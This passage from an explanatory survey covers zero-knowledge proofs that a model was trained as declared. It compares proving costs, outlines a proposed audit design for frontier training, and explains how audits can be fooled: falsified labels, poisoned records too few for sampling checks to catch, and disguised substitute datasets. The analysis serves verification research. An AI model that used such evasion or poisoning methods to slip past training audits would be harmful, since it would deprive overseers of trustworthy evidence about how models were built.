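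Training is much harder to prove than a single use of a finished model. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), this is because training is long, often uses randomness, and has steps that depend on earlier ones. The proof also has to cover every gradient and parameter update. Xia and colleagues report that proving one fine-tuning step for a model with seven billion parameters uses about 2.9 terabytes of processor memory in total. The work fits on an 80-gigabyte processor only because the software handles one layer at a time.

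The table gives the time to prove one training step. The figures for Kaizen and ZkAudit come from the comparison in *zkLLMPoT*, and the others from Xia and colleagues. The researchers used different hardware and settings, so the times are only a rough guide to how long proving takes.

| System | What the trainer updates | Time to prove one step |
|---|---|---|
| Kaizen | All of an image classifier with 10.1 million parameters | 882 seconds |
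| ZkAudit | An image classifier with 3.5 million parameters | 328 seconds |
| VeriLoRA | A small add-on to a language model with 3 to 13 billion parameters | 122–249 seconds |
| *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* | A small add-on to a language model | 17–31 seconds |

At Kaizen's speed, proving 78,000 steps one after another would take more than two years. Verification is much faster, at about 0.13 seconds per step. VeriLoRA handles much larger models because it leaves the original parameters fixed and trains only an add-on, but proving a step still takes about a thousand times as long as performing it. Its proof also does not cover how the original model was trained.

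Most of these systems prove training done in integer or fixed-point arithmetic, so the trainer has to train that way too. This would suit Baluta's LSB test.

*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) proposed a way to verify ordinary floating-point training for the largest models. The trainer would commit to the architecture, dataset and initial parameters, then publish hashes of intermediate results throughout the run. An auditor would choose steps and results at random, and the trainer would prove that the declared computation produced them.

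The auditor would also place a device on the network to hash the data passing between the trainer's machines. Otherwise, the trainer could invent a consistent set of hashes for a run that never took place on those machines. The device would not hash data moving between processors inside one machine.

For each challenge, the auditor could check 4,605 random entries of a result. If at least 1% of the entries were wrong, the chance of missing them all would be at most about 10⁻²⁰. But if only one entry in a million were wrong, the auditor would miss it more than 99.5% of the time.

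Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that their design, which no one has built yet, would add 2 to 10% to the cost of training a model with 405 billion parameters, excluding the cost of making the proofs. They expect a deployable prototype to take about three years. They list 13 unsolved problems and consider proving gradient calculations at a useful scale the riskiest.

### Correct training on unacceptable data

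A proof of training defeats many false logs, including the invented checkpoints that passed proof-of-learning.

Like a commitment, however, the proof does not rule out a falsified dataset. Suppose a lender wants its model to reject applicants from a particular district. It takes 5,000 loans that residents repaid and labels them as defaults. It then commits to the altered dataset, trains a model as declared and produces a valid proof. The lender knows a dataset that the algorithm turns into the model, so it meets the definition in *ZKBoost*. To detect the fraud, an auditor would have to compare the labels with payment records.

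Some systems combine a proof of training with restrictions on the data. In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, the proof fails if the trainer exceeds a quota or uses an example that the declared policy forbids. This could stop a hospital from using records outside an approved collection, but it can't show that the approved records are accurate or that the policy is sensible.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest running a public classifier on a random sample of the committed data. The trainer would prove that the classifier flagged no more than a permitted share of the records. A sample of 10,000 records would estimate this share to within about 1.6 percentage points with 99% confidence. The check could reveal widespread problems, but it would usually miss a small attack. If 250 records in a dataset of 100 million were poisoned, the sample would have about a 2.5% chance of including one.

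An auditor can also test the model without relying on the declared data, for example by using *zkLLMPoT* to check the model's loss on a disputed text. An unusually low loss suggests that the model memorised the text, which could be evidence against a trainer who left it out of the declared dataset. The test would not settle the dispute, because a model can learn a famous passage from quotations elsewhere, and a text that appeared only once in training may barely lower the loss.

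Baluta called for a more powerful test that does not assume an honest setup phase. No published test fully does this. *Training Witnesses* comes closest among the working systems because it lets the trainer write the setup and checks the run as it happens. But it does not evaluate the dataset or establish where the starting parameters came from.

A trainer with a suitable substitute dataset could pass even a perfect check of the run. For example, it could commit to the mirrored records from linear regression and openly train on them. An OVIG audit, a replay of every step and a zero-knowledge proof would all correctly confirm that the declared run took place, even though training on the original records would have produced the same model. A test could rule this out only by comparing the declared dataset with the alternatives that the trainer could have disguised, and none of these systems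 does so.
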